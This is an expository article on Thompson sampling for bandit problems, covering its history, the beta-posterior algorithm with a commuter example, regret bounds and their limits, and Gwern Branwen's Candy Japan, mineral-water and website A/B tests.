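# Thompson sampling as a heuristic for balancing exploration and exploitation

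## The problem and how to run the rule

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose values are uncertain. Someone who follows it chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that the option is the best. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. Technology companies adopted it around 2010, and it is now a standard way to decide which advertisement or web page to show.

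A commuter can drive to work by route A or route B. She has arrived on time on 8 of the 20 mornings she took A and on 1 of the 2 mornings she took B. Each morning she learns only about the route she took. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown average payoffs likewise sees only what the chosen machine pays. Each option is called an arm, and the result of choosing it once is the reward, which here is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late.

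Exploitation is choosing the route that looks best now, and exploration is choosing a route to learn about it. The value of exploration depends on the horizon, the number of choices over which results count. If the commuter changes jobs tomorrow, another trial of B teaches her nothing she can use. If she has 200 mornings left, it might benefit her many times over.

Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Suppose A's true rate of on-time arrival is 40% and B's is 55%. Each morning the commuter chooses A, she loses 0.15 on-time arrivals in expectation, which adds up to three over twenty such mornings. Over T choices, regret is E[Σ(θ* − θₜ)], where θ* is the best arm's true success rate and θₜ is the true rate of the arm chosen on occasion t. The commuter can't calculate her regret because she doesn't know the true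 rates, but researchers can calculate regret in simulations where they set the rates themselves.

Epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are common alternatives to Thompson sampling. Under epsilon-greedy, she would take a random route on a fixed share of mornings, say one in ten, and the route that looks best so far on the rest. Under UCB, she would estimate a plausible best-case value for each route, more generous for routes she has tried less, and take the route with the highest value.

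### Thompson's question

In 1933 Thompson, then in Yale's pathology department, published a paper in *Biometrika* on how to calculate the probability that one unknown probability exceeds another, given a sample from each. The motivation was medical, since some patients need treatment before anyone can collect more data. Thompson saw no objection to "the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action", in a passage that Jacko (2019) quotes in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*. Thompson also argued that waiting for a big sample doesn't settle the matter, because a critic can call any number of observations too few.

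Thompson proposed computing the probability that one treatment is better than the other, and using it to decide how many of the next patients receive that treatment. This would not be the best possible method, but it might bring "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". It is less clear whether Thompson meant a random draw for each patient. The statistician Don Berry, interviewed by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012) in *Celebrating 70*, pointed out that Thompson wrote of fixing the fraction of patients who get a treatment, and that the randomized clinical trial came more than a decade later.

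The idea was then almost forgotten. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), it seems to have been the first adaptive trial design proposed. Yet Jacko notes that the mathematician Herbert Robbins posed the two-armed problem again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. Many later researchers looked for exactly optimal strategies, which are very hard to find. Peter Whittle recalled that Allied analysts had worn themselves out on the problem during the Second World War, and that someone suggested dropping it over Germany "as the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

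Researchers independently rediscovered the rule several times in the following decades. Berry adopted a version for cancer trials after moving to the M. D. Anderson cancer centre in 1999, partly because the optimal strategies were deterministic and Berry wanted some randomization. The wider revival came from industry. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, described the rule for website experiments at Google, and Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested it on advertising and news data at Yahoo. Chapelle and Li found it "surprisingly unpopular" given how simple it was and how well it performed, and suspected that the lack of theory had put people off. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, credit such studies with reviving it. Most of the theory, including bounds on regret, came later.

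### The algorithm for yes/no rewards

To run the rule, the commuter needs to write down what she believes about each route. Her prior is a probability distribution over the route's unknown success rate before she takes the data into account, and her posterior is the distribution afterwards. For yes/no rewards, the beta distribution is a convenient choice. Beta(a, b) is a curve over the rates from 0 to 1, with mean a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally likely.

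1. Give each arm a pair of counts, a = 1 and b = 1.
2. For each arm, draw one random number from Beta(a, b). In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(RAND(), a, b) does this.
3. Play the arm with the highest draw.
4. After a success, add 1 to that arm's a. After a failure, add 1 to its b. Leave the other arms alone.
5. Go back to step 2 for the next choice.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn of a common mistake at step 2, which is to draw a plausible outcome for each arm instead of a plausible success *rate*. Someone who simulates one success or failure per arm and breaks ties at random will keep choosing worse arms even after learning the true rates. With two arms known to succeed 60% and 40% of the time, that person would play the worse arm 40% of the time indefinitely.

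Why does one draw per arm select each arm with exactly the probability that it is best? The posterior assigns a probability to every possible pair of true rates. The commuter's two draws follow that same distribution. So the chance that her draw for B comes out above her draw for A is the posterior probability that B's true rate is above A's:

P(play arm k) = P(draw for k is the highest) = P(θₖ is the highest | data)

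The argument works for any number of arms, and she never has to calculate the probability on the right. If she wants it, she can estimate it by repeating the draws a few thousand times and counting how often each arm wins.

### The commuter's next morning

With two arms and flat priors an exact answer is also available. Thompson worked it out in 1933, and Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) reproduce it in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*. Write r for an arm's successes, s for its failures, n for its trials, and C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from m. Then

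P(B is better) = Σ C(r_A + r_B − i, r_A) × C(s_A + s_B + 1 + i, s_A) / C(n_A + n_B + 2, n_A + 1),

with i running from 0 to r_B. Route A, at 8 in 20, has the posterior Beta(9,13). Route B, at 1 in 2, has Beta(2,2). The sum has two terms, 9 × 91 and 1 × 455, which add up to 1,274. The denominator is 2,024. So she takes B with probability 0.629. One more trial of B changes this a good deal:

| Route B's record | Posterior for B | Mean of posterior | Probability of taking B |
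|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (now) | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.629 |
| 1 in 3 (late once more) | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | 0.468 |
| 2 in 3 (on time once more) | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 | 0.791 |

Route A's mean is 0.409 in every row. After the extra failure, B looks slightly worse than A, so a commuter who always took the apparent best would go back to A and try B again only if A's average fell below B's. A commuter using Thompson sampling still takes B on nearly half of mornings, because after only three trials B could easily be the better road.

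She would learn much less from another morning on A. The 0.629 would fall to 0.593 if she arrived on time and rise to 0.654 if she was late. Readers can also use the table to check their code. She currently expects B to succeed half the time, so the average of 0.468 and 0.791 must equal 0.629, up to rounding. If she could predict which way new evidence would shift her estimate on average, she should have shifted it already.

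Thin evidence pulls the shares towards an even split, however, so it doesn't always favour the little-tried arm. If the commuter knew that B's rate was exactly 0.5, she would take it on 81% of mornings rather than 63%. A little-tried arm gets extra plays when it looks worse than the leader but might still turn out better. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one arm has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, another has 400 in 1,000 and a third has 2 in 5. The last two have the same observed rate, but Thompson sampling gives the third arm 18% of the next plays and the second almost none, with 82% going to the first. Epsilon-greedy would divide its random plays evenly among all three, even though a thousand trials have shown that the second is very unlikely to be the best.

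Exploration decreases automatically as the posteriors narrow. Scott compares an arm with 20 successes and 30 failures to one with 2 successes and 1 failure. The first arm looks weaker but has about an 18% chance of being best. If the second arm instead has 20 successes and 10 failures, which is the same success rate, that chance drops to 0.8%. If two arms are equally good, the split of plays between them may keep changing indefinitely, but this doesn't reduce the expected reward.

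### Beyond yes and no

Thompson sampling draws one complete model of the situation from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that model were true, observes the result, updates the posterior, and repeats. For rewards measured in minutes or money, the model might be a normal distribution for each arm. If the belief about an arm's mean reward has mean μ and variance σ², and single rewards vary around the true mean with variance τ², a reward R changes μ to (μ/σ² + R/τ²)/(1/σ² + 1/τ²). This is the average of μ and R, weighted by their precisions, 1/σ² and 1/τ².

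The model can also connect the arms, so that trying one gives information about others. Russo and colleagues simulate a commuter choosing among 184,756 possible routes through a road network, far too many to try. She draws a travel time for every stretch of road, drives the route that is shortest under those times, and updates her beliefs about the stretches she used. In their simulations this approached the best possible travel times quickly, while epsilon-greedy, which explores by picking routes at random, learned far more slowly. Scott simulates web pages built from four design features, which give 120 combinations. A model that treated each combination as a separate arm lost an average of 745 conversions (visitors doing what the site wanted) in 10,000 trials, compared with playing the best page throughout, while a model that learned about the features themselves lost 166. This gain depends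 on the features affecting conversions in the way the model assumes, as they did in the simulation.

### What the user has to decide

**The prior.** A beta prior acts like trials run before the start, so Beta(2,38) counts as forty trials with a 5% success rate. The flat Beta(1,1) is a common default, but it is not neutral. Sokolova and colleagues point out that it makes a 95% success rate as likely as a 50% one, which is absurd for most treatments. It is also absurd for most web pages. Where pages convert one visitor in twenty, a flat prior gives an untried page an expected rate of 50%, higher than any page already tested. Every new arm then gets a lot of traffic during a long opening phase, however poor it is.

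The effect of a poor prior usually wears off. Chapelle and Li ran the rule with a flat prior on ten arms, one that succeeded 10% of the time and nine that succeeded 8% of the time, and it still beat UCB. A prior that is both confident and too low does more damage, because the user hardly ever plays the arm and so doesn't collect the data that would correct the prior. In the log, such an arm has a tiny share of plays from the first day and almost no trials. Rerunning the calculation with a wider prior will show whether the evidence or the prior is keeping the arm's share low.

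**The reward.** The commuter will get more of whatever she counts as the reward. A route that is usually two minutes early but occasionally an hour late may be better for punctual arrivals and worse for average travel time. If she chooses the measure badly, the recorded reward rises while the outcome she cares about stays flat or gets worse, so it helps to log both. Counting the wrong thing is most tempting when the real outcome takes months to appear. For such delays, *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses intermediate outcomes to update beliefs about the final one. How much this helps depends on how well the intermediate outcomes predict the final one, and if they predict nothing, the guarantee is no better than for waiting.

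**Delay and batches.** Results often arrive in hourly or daily batches, and the posterior doesn't change between updates. Because Thompson sampling is random, it still spreads choices over the plausible arms during that time, while a deterministic rule such as UCB repeats one arm. Chapelle and Li compared the two over a million rounds with a changing pool of ten items, and found that long delays increased regret for both but more for UCB. With feedback after every round, regret was 9,105 for Thompson sampling and 24,145 for UCB. With feedback every 32 rounds, Thompson sampling's regret barely rose, to 9,451, while UCB's rose to 28,148. With feedback every 1,000 rounds, the figures were 59,256 and 226,220.

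One easy mistake is to draw once per batch instead of once per choice, which sends the entire batch to a single arm. Another is to count pending results as failures. This makes an arm look bad just because it has recently received a lot of traffic, so its share swings up and down for no real reason.

The basic algorithm assumes that success rates don't drift. Suppose an arm has 600 successes in 1,000 trials and its true rate then falls to 30%. It takes about 500 more plays for its posterior mean to drop to 50%. A warning sign is an arm that still gets nearly all the plays while its recent success rate falls. A simple remedy is to multiply every arm's accumulated successes and failures by a factor slightly below 1 each round, leaving the original prior unchanged. With a factor of 0.99, the memory is about 100 rounds, and the same arm, if played every round, gets down to 50% in about 40 plays.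 The posteriors of neglected arms also move back towards the prior, so those arms get retried. If the rates aren't changing, however, discounting means that exploration never stops, and clearly inferior arms keep getting a steady share of the plays. Scott suggests a more careful alternative, a statistical model in which the rates change slowly.

The algorithm has no setting for the horizon. A user with few choices left may want less exploration, and can get it by narrowing the posterior before sampling from it. When Chapelle and Li did this, average regret often fell, except over very long runs. However, some individual runs had very high regret.

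### Two kinds of probability matching

Thompson sampling is also called "probability matching", so it can be confused with a well-known habit that psychologists call by the same name. Suppose a light comes up red 70% of the time and green 30%, and someone has to guess the next colour. People who match probabilities in the psychologists' sense guess red 70% of the time, and they are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If they always guessed red, they would be right 70% of the time.

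Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, rather than with the frequency at which its outcome occurs, and this probability changes as evidence comes in. Starting from a flat prior on the share of reds, someone using the rule who had seen 7 reds in 10 would guess red with probability 0.89. After 70 reds in 100, the probability would be over 0.999. Even the few green guesses that remain are wasted here, because the guesser sees the colour either way and so gains nothing by exploring. The commuter can gain from exploring, because she finds out how route B would have gone only if she takes it.

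## What the regret guarantees promise and what they assume

Regret adds up arm by arm. Write Δᵢ for the gap between arm i's true success rate and the best arm's, and Nᵢ for the number of times the user plays arm i in T rounds. Then

regret = Σ Δᵢ × E[Nᵢ],

so keeping regret low means rarely playing arms that are much worse than the best.

If two arms succeed 50% and 60% of the time, an epsilon-greedy user who picks at random in one round out of ten gives half of those random rounds to the worse arm. She loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per round on average, even long after the data have shown which arm is better. The loss adds up to 50 successes in 10,000 rounds and 5,000 in a million. To keep it from growing at this constant rate, she has to explore less and less often, but she can't stop exploring while she might still be wrong about which arm is better.

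### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985 Herbert Robbins, who had revived the two-armed problem in 1952, and the statistician Tze Leung Lai found a limit on how slowly regret can grow. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, give the exact condition. The limit applies to any rule whose regret eventually grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the arms' true rates. This excludes rules like "always play arm 1", which has no regret at all if arm 1 happens to be the best. Under any rule that meets the condition, the expected number of plays of a worse arm with success rate θᵢ must in the long run reach at least about

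ln T / D(θᵢ, θ*), where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence a single play gives, on average, that an arm's rate is p rather than q. If two rates are close, each play gives little evidence about which is higher, so the user needs more plays.

For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D is 0.0204. Over T = 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21, so the formula (ln T)/D gives about 451 plays of the worse arm and a loss of about 45 successes compared with always playing the better arm. Splitting the rounds equally between the arms would lose 500.

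The bound describes a limit as T grows and leaves out terms that can matter a lot when T is finite, so the 45 is not a forecast. If the rates are 0.50 and 0.51, the same formula gives 46,000 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds, which is impossible. It also gives a loss of 460 successes, though playing the worse arm every time would lose only 100.

### Experiments before proofs

When Chapelle and Li ran their tests, the existing theory showed only that average regret per round eventually goes to zero. They simulated 10 or 100 arms, with the best succeeding 50% of the time and the others either 40% or 48%, and averaged 100 runs of at least a million rounds each. Thompson sampling's regret grew with the logarithm of time, at close to the rate in the Lai–Robbins formula, and was lower than UCB's.

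Chapelle and Li's advertising test used 66,373 real ads and about 13,000 real page visits an hour over four days, with simulated clicks. Standard Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.81%, and a version that halved the posterior's standard deviations had 3.72%. The best setting of a UCB rule had 4.14%. Epsilon-greedy had 4.98% at its best setting, about the same as the 5.00% from always showing the apparent best ad without exploring, and choosing at random had 31.95%. Chapelle and Li suggest that changes in the users and pages already produced some exploration. Because the clicks came from the same kind of model that the algorithms were fitting, this test can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

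They also used 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page from June 2009. Yahoo had shown these visitors a random article from a pool of about 20, so they could estimate how many real clicks each rule would have earned. UCB did well when click data arrived every 10 minutes but much worse with longer delays. With a one-hour delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the alternatives.

### Proofs for fixed arms

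*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof of logarithmic regret. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, regret after T rounds is at most of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. For more arms, the bound is of order (Σ 1/Δᵢ²)² × ln T, where Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm and arm i, and the sum excludes the best arm. The proof assumes that each arm's rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution between 0 and 1, that each reward is seen immediately, and that the algorithm starts from a flat prior. If rewards aren't yes/no, the algorithm flips a coin whose chance of success equals the reward and records the result. The bounds hold for any true mean rewards, so they don't require the prior to be right.

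This bound is very loose in practice. The two-arm proof starts by allowing the worse arm 24 ln T/Δ² plays. For arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 over 10,000 rounds, that is about 22,000 plays, more than twice the number of rounds.

Kaufmann and colleagues then proved that Thompson sampling attains the Lai–Robbins bound for yes/no rewards and a flat prior. For every ε > 0,

regret ≤ (1 + ε) Σ Δᵢ (ln T + ln ln T)/D(θᵢ, θ*) + C,

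where C depends on ε and the true rates but not on T. Over a long enough run, the leading term dominates, and ε can be as small as one likes. By comparison, the published guarantee for UCB1, a standard UCB rule, has a leading term of 8 ln T/Δ, or 737 lost successes in the example instead of 45. But C may be large, so this comparison doesn't show which rule loses less in 10,000 rounds.

Bounds of this kind also become useless when the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are tiny. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) gave a simpler proof of the result and added a bound of order √(N T ln T) for N arms that holds whatever the gaps are. No rule can do better than order √(NT) in the worst case, so Thompson sampling is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

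The main idea of these proofs is that each play of a bad arm makes further plays of it less likely. The user plays the 50% arm only when its draw beats the 60% arm's. Each play narrows the 50% arm's posterior, and after a number of plays proportional to ln T, its draws rarely come near 0.6.

The harder part is showing that the user doesn't neglect the better arm after some early bad luck. UCB always gives a neglected arm a bonus, but a draw from the posterior is as likely to be low as high. Suppose the 60% arm fails on its first three plays, while the other arm's posterior has already settled near 0.5. The better arm's posterior is then Beta(1,4), and its draw exceeds 0.5 only one time in sixteen, so the user plays the worse arm about 15 times before trying the better one again. A fourth failure would roughly double that wait but would happen only 40% of the time, so longer losing streaks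 add less and less to the expected loss. The Agrawal and Goyal proof adds up these waits.

### Regret averaged over the prior

The results above hold for any fixed set of success rates. Bayesian regret averages the regret over possible sets, weighted by the user's prior. It suits problems where the user knows something in advance or where the arms are related, but a rule with low Bayesian regret may do badly in cases that are unlikely under the prior.

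Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy found two ways to bound the expected regret of Thompson sampling. One, in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), uses a link to UCB. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best arm. If someone calculates an upper confidence bound for every arm from the same data, the played arm's bound therefore equals the best arm's bound on average. When the best arm's true rate is below its bound, as it nearly always is, the expected regret in that round is at most the amount by which the played arm's bound exceeds its true rate. This excess also limits regret under UCB, and it shrinks as the user gathers data on that arm. Thompson sampling doesn't require the user to calculate the bounds, and the argument works with whichever valid bounds are tightest.

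*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) shows that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling with K arms and T rounds is at most 14√(KT) under any prior, and that for some priors no rule can get below √(KT)/20. The upper bound therefore grows at the right rate, but the constants leave a wide gap between the two bounds, which are 1,980 and 7 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

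The other argument gives smaller numbers. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measured the user's uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the prior probability that arm i is the best. H is zero if she is certain and ln K if all K arms are equally likely. They then defined the information ratio for a round as

(expected regret)² / (expected reduction in entropy).

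*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best arm. Under Thompson sampling, the ratio never exceeds K/2 if rewards vary by at most 1. With two arms, then, a round with an expected loss of 0.1 must reduce entropy by at least 0.01 on average. The user can't remove more entropy than she started with, which leads to

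Bayesian regret ≤ √(K × H × T / 2).

For two equally likely arms, H is 0.693, and the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 83. The worst case spreads the learning evenly over all the rounds, with a loss of 0.0083 in each. If the prior is 95% sure of the winner, H falls to 0.199 and the bound to about 45. (It is a coincidence that the Lai–Robbins example also gave 45.)

Actual losses can be much lower than the bound. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, simulated ten arms with yes/no rewards for 1,000 rounds, drawing the true success rates from a flat prior. The formula gives a bound of 107, but Thompson sampling lost 28.1 on average. The bound limits only the average loss, and one run in ten lost more than 46.

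The bound also improves when arms share information. If each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights, d replaces K in the bound. For 1,000 equally likely arms and 10,000 rounds, describing the arms with ten features reduces the bound from 5,877 to 588. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when arms are closely related, the user can achieve low regret with only a rough idea of which is best, which takes much less information than identifying the best arm exactly. *A Bit Better?* (2021) tightens the bound for many arms by measuring information differently.

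### What the rule trades off

Proofs that regret is low don't explain how a single random draw manages to balance exploration and exploitation. Qu and colleagues gave an explanation in October 2025. With two arms, the user can set the expected reward of her next choice, x, anywhere between the two posterior means by deciding how often to play each arm. Thompson sampling gives the x in that range that minimises

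(M − x)² + c × x.

M is the expected success rate of whichever arm is better, so M − x is the expected regret of the next round. Minimising the first term alone would mean always playing the apparent best arm, which the second term penalises. The coefficient c is the covariance between the difference in the arms' rates and the identity of the better arm, coded as +1 or −1, so it goes to zero as doubt about which arm is better disappears. They also proved that multiplying c by any constant other than 1 would, under some priors, leave the user stuck on one arm while the other might be better.

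The same analysis shows where Thompson sampling explores too much. Suppose one arm has 4 successes in 7 trials and another has 499 in 998. The first arm looks better and is also far more informative to play. Thompson sampling still plays the second arm next with a probability of about 36%, because that is the chance that it is the better arm. Qu and colleagues suggest always playing the arm that looks better when it is also the more informative one. In a simulation from this starting point, the change reduced regret substantially, and they proved that regret still grows no faster than √T. They also approximated the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets. For two yes/no arms with flat priors, its regret over the first 20 rounds was more than 30% below that of Thompson sampling.

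### Where the guarantees stop helping

The bounds assume that a bad choice reduces only the reward in that round and doesn't remove later options. Even when this is true, the bounds may be of little use to a user.

A regret bound that averages over the prior can understate the possible loss if the prior is wrong. The user who was 95% sure of the winner had a bound of 45, but her prior gave the other arm only a 5% chance of being best. Her average loss could stay within that bound even if she lost about 890 in those cases (the unrounded bound divided by 0.05). If she was overconfident, 890 is the relevant ceiling. A flat prior is safer in this respect because the results for fixed arms hold for it whatever the true rates are.

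If the model is wrong, regret can grow in proportion to time. Suppose two features of a web page each reduce sales alone but increase them together, and the designer uses a model that adds up the effects of individual features. She may become certain that the page with both features is a bad one, even though it is the best, and stop showing it. She then never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

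The proofs of logarithmic regret assume that success rates never change. Regret stays logarithmic because the user plays the worse arm less and less often. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the Lai–Robbins formula implies about one play of the worse arm in every 200 rounds by round 10,000. If that arm's rate then rose to 0.7, the user would at first have only about five plays in the next 1,000 rounds to detect the change. Discounting old data helps, but regret then grows in proportion to time if the rates are constant.

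The information bound is uninformative when there are many arms and few rounds. With 1,000 arms that are equally likely to be best, the bound is larger than the number of rounds until about round 3,450, but no algorithm can lose more than one success per round.

Thompson sampling itself can also do badly when there are many arms and few rounds left. Suppose a user with flat priors on 1,000 arms has tried only one, which succeeded 9 times out of 10. The highest of the 999 draws for the untried arms will usually be above 0.99, so she will replay the good arm only about once in 9,000 rounds. If she has 100 rounds left, she can expect about 83 successes from playing only that arm. Under Thompson sampling, she will spend nearly all of those rounds on new arms and get about 50 successes. With a million rounds left, trying the new arms would be worthwhile.

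**Informative actions that are never best.** Russo and Van Roy give an example in which exactly one of K arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing. One further action pays 1/(2n), where n is the number of the winning arm, so it pays at most a half but reveals the winner immediately. Thompson sampling never takes this action because it cannot be the best one, and UCB doesn't take it either. With 1,000 arms, Thompson sampling tries them one at a time and needs about 500 tries on average to find the winner. Taking the revealing action first would lose less than one unit of reward in total.

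Russo and Van Roy admit that the example is contrived, but a similar problem arises when a shop recommends products. If the shop knew a customer's type, it would show only products for that type. Thompson sampling therefore shows products for one type at a time, although a mixed selection would reveal the customer's type much faster.

Information-directed sampling, an alternative to Thompson sampling, chooses action probabilities that minimise the information ratio. It takes the revealing action in the first example and shows a mixed selection in the second. Its information ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's, so the same regret bounds apply. In the simulation with ten ordinary arms, where the revealing-action problem doesn't arise, its average regret was 18.0, against 28.1 for Thompson sampling.

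Information-directed sampling takes more computation than Thompson sampling, which needs only one draw per arm. For yes/no rewards, its work per choice grows with K² × n, where K is the number of arms and n is the number of grid points used to approximate each posterior. With 1,000 arms and 1,000 grid points, that is about a billion operations. A version that needs less computation replaces the information measure with a variance, and it lost 18.1 in the same simulation. Both versions also require a model of what each action would reveal about the others, and the revealing action is useful only to someone who knows how to interpret its payoff.

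## Choosing a design for A/B tests and self-experiments: Gwern Branwen's cases

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who publishes essays, statistical analyses and self-experiments on his website. He has recommended bandit methods several times, simulated Thompson sampling once and run a variant of it once. Many of his cases are A/B tests, which randomly assign people to different versions of something, such as a web page, and compare the results. Before choosing how to assign people, a tester has to decide what the test is for, such as earning as much as possible while it runs, finding the best option, or measuring how much the options differ.

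### Earning: the Candy Japan boxes

Candy Japan, a small firm that posts sweets to subscribers, began testing a decorated box against its plain one in November 2015. The plain box cost $0.34 and the decorated one $0.67. Of the 439 customers who got the decorated box, 168 cancelled (38.3%), compared with 175 of the 442 who got the plain one (39.6%). The firm used an ordinary fixed test and found no significant difference.

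In *Candy Japan's new box A/B test*, Branwen asked whether the firm should switch from a plain box to a decorated one. He estimated that a customer brings in about $5.70 of profit a month and stays for two and a half months, so the decorated box had to cut the cancellation rate by about 2.16 percentage points to pay for itself. His posterior probability was 56% that it reduced cancellations at all and 7% that it reduced them enough, so he advised keeping the plain box.

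Branwen then asked whether a larger test would be worth its cost. More data are worth paying for only if they might change the decision. He simulated the results of further tests, calculated what the firm would gain by acting on each result, and averaged the gains.

| Extra customers per box | Average gain from the results | Extra cost of decorated boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4 | $330 |
| 2,000 | $34 | $660 |
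| 5,000 | $306 | $1,650 |
| 8,000 | $442 | $2,640 |

No test size was worth its cost. By the same method, the firm's original test was worth nothing, because none of the simulated results with 442 customers per box would have led the firm to switch. Branwen also estimated that knowing the answer for certain was worth $10,773, but he left out the cost of the boxes. Including it lowers the value to about $750.

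These results depend heavily on the prior. Branwen wanted one that put 95% of its weight on cancellation rates between 34% and 44%. The one he used, Beta(900,1407), puts 95% between about 37% and 41%, apparently because he matched his range to the most extreme of 100,000 random draws. His prior has the weight of 2,307 earlier customers for each box, while one that fitted his description would have the weight of about 365. By a normal approximation, the wider prior raises the chance that the decorated box pays for itself from 7% to about 28%. The plain box is still the better choice on the existing data, but with the wider prior, testing 2,000 more customers per box would be worth about $5,000 rather than $34, so the firm should have kept testing.

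Branwen also considered adaptive tests. In principle, working backwards from the last customer gives the best possible plan, but Neil Shepperd's program for doing this ran out of memory beyond 242 customers. Under Branwen's prior, the best plan for 242 customers never used the decorated box.

Thompson sampling needs far less computation. Branwen's simulated sampler drew a cancellation rate for each box from the posterior, converted the difference into long-run profit, subtracted the cost of the boxes, and sent the decorated box only if the result was positive. After the firm's real test, it would have sent the decorated box to 7% of customers, rather than the 56% it would have chosen by comparing cancellation rates alone. In a 2018 comment on a statistics blog, Branwen complained that introductory examples hide the step of choosing the action that minimises the real loss under the sampled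 model, because they use yes/no rewards, for which the success rate is also the expected reward.

Branwen simulated 20,000 customers, starting from the prior alone, with one package a day and a 31-day wait for each result.

| True effect of the decorated box on cancellations | Customers who got it |
|---|---|
| 5 points more (unprofitable) | 172 |
| No difference (unprofitable) | 283 |
| 0.2 points fewer, as estimated from the real test (unprofitable) | 274 |
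| 5 points fewer (profitable) | 10,764 |

The sampler wasted little on the bad boxes, but it took until about customer 10,000 to favour the good one. At the firm's 344 new customers a month, that is about 29 months. The narrow prior partly explains the delay. It gave the decorated box only about a 7% chance of paying at the start, so only about 7% of the first customers received that box. Branwen ran each scenario once, so his results don't show how often the sampler would take much longer or settle on the wrong box.

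### Finding the best: eight waters

Branwen ran an adaptive test on himself to learn whether expensive water tastes better than tap water. In *Self-Blinded Mineral Water Taste Test*, he compared tap water with seven bottled brands, two at a time, in 67 blinded comparisons. He poured the two waters into identical mugs, one with a mark underneath, and spun them on a turntable with his eyes closed. He sipped from both, chose the one that tasted better and looked for the mark.

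Branwen wanted to find the best water in as few comparisons as possible, which statisticians call best-arm identification. The rewards during the experiment didn't matter, since a sip of worse water does almost no harm. He rejected plain Thompson sampling because it concentrates on the leader and tests the runner-up too little. An arm that is 95% likely to be best gets 95% of the next plays, even when the remaining doubt is mostly about how good the second arm is.

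Branwen adapted an algorithm that Mellor published in 2014. Mellor's version takes the arm with the highest posterior mean as the leader and draws one random value for each of the others. If any draw beats the leader's mean, it plays that arm, and otherwise it plays the leader. Branwen needed pairs, so he always compared the leader with the other water that had the highest draw. Weak waters soon dropped out, and he kept comparing the leader with strong alternatives. He didn't know whether this method was optimal.

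Branwen ranked the waters by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The model gives each water a score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between the two scores. Fiji had a 0.72 probability of being the best, followed by Poland Spring at 0.15 and Aquafina at 0.11. Branwen judged the differences among the decent waters too small to matter and kept drinking tap water.

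The 0.72 is less reliable than it looks. The test began with a fixed rotation through the waters, and Branwen then entered four results backwards, which briefly steered the algorithm toward the worst water. Fiji ran out at comparison 41, and he returned to a rotation. The algorithm therefore worked as intended for only about 30 of the 67 comparisons. In the published data, Fiji and Poland Spring met 18 times and won nine each. Fiji's lead came from beating Aquafina all seven times they met, yet Aquafina beat Poland Spring five times out of six, a pattern that a single scale can't reproduce well. The model also allowed for very large differences between waters. Branwen noted that a better model would have assumed they were similar, which would probably have lowered the 0.72.

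### Measuring: the website tests

Most of Branwen's experiments on his website split visitors evenly among fixed versions. *A/B testing long-form readability on Gwern.net* records years of these experiments. He usually counted a visit as a success if the reader stayed for 40 seconds. In 2013 he compared six page widths over 109,772 visits. Success rates ranged from 13.7% to 14.5%, with no clear relation to width. He also found very little difference among four fonts over 142,983 visits.

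That year he also tested two identical versions of the site against each other. Early on, one had a success rate of 18% and the other 14%. After 14,847 visits, the rates were 16.2% and 15.9%. Thompson sampling would have sent more visitors to the early leader, which would have done no harm because the versions were identical, but anyone who reported the early gap as an effect would have been wrong.

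The largest test of this kind ran for 318 days in 2022 and 2023 and covered 719,549 page views. In *A/B Testing Indentation & Justification*, Branwen randomly gave the whole site one of four combinations of paragraph indentation and text justification each day. He randomised by day because a design might affect how often people share a page, as well as how each visitor behaves. The effective sample is therefore 318 days, not the number of page views. Branwen estimated that each change had an effect close to zero, roughly −2% to +1%, and kept the existing design. However, his prior put 95% of its weight within 2% of zero. An ordinary regression without that prior was consistent with indentation lowering page views by about 7% or raising them by about 4% when the text was unjustified. Branwen's results are mostly null, and he names the harm from advertising as the exception.

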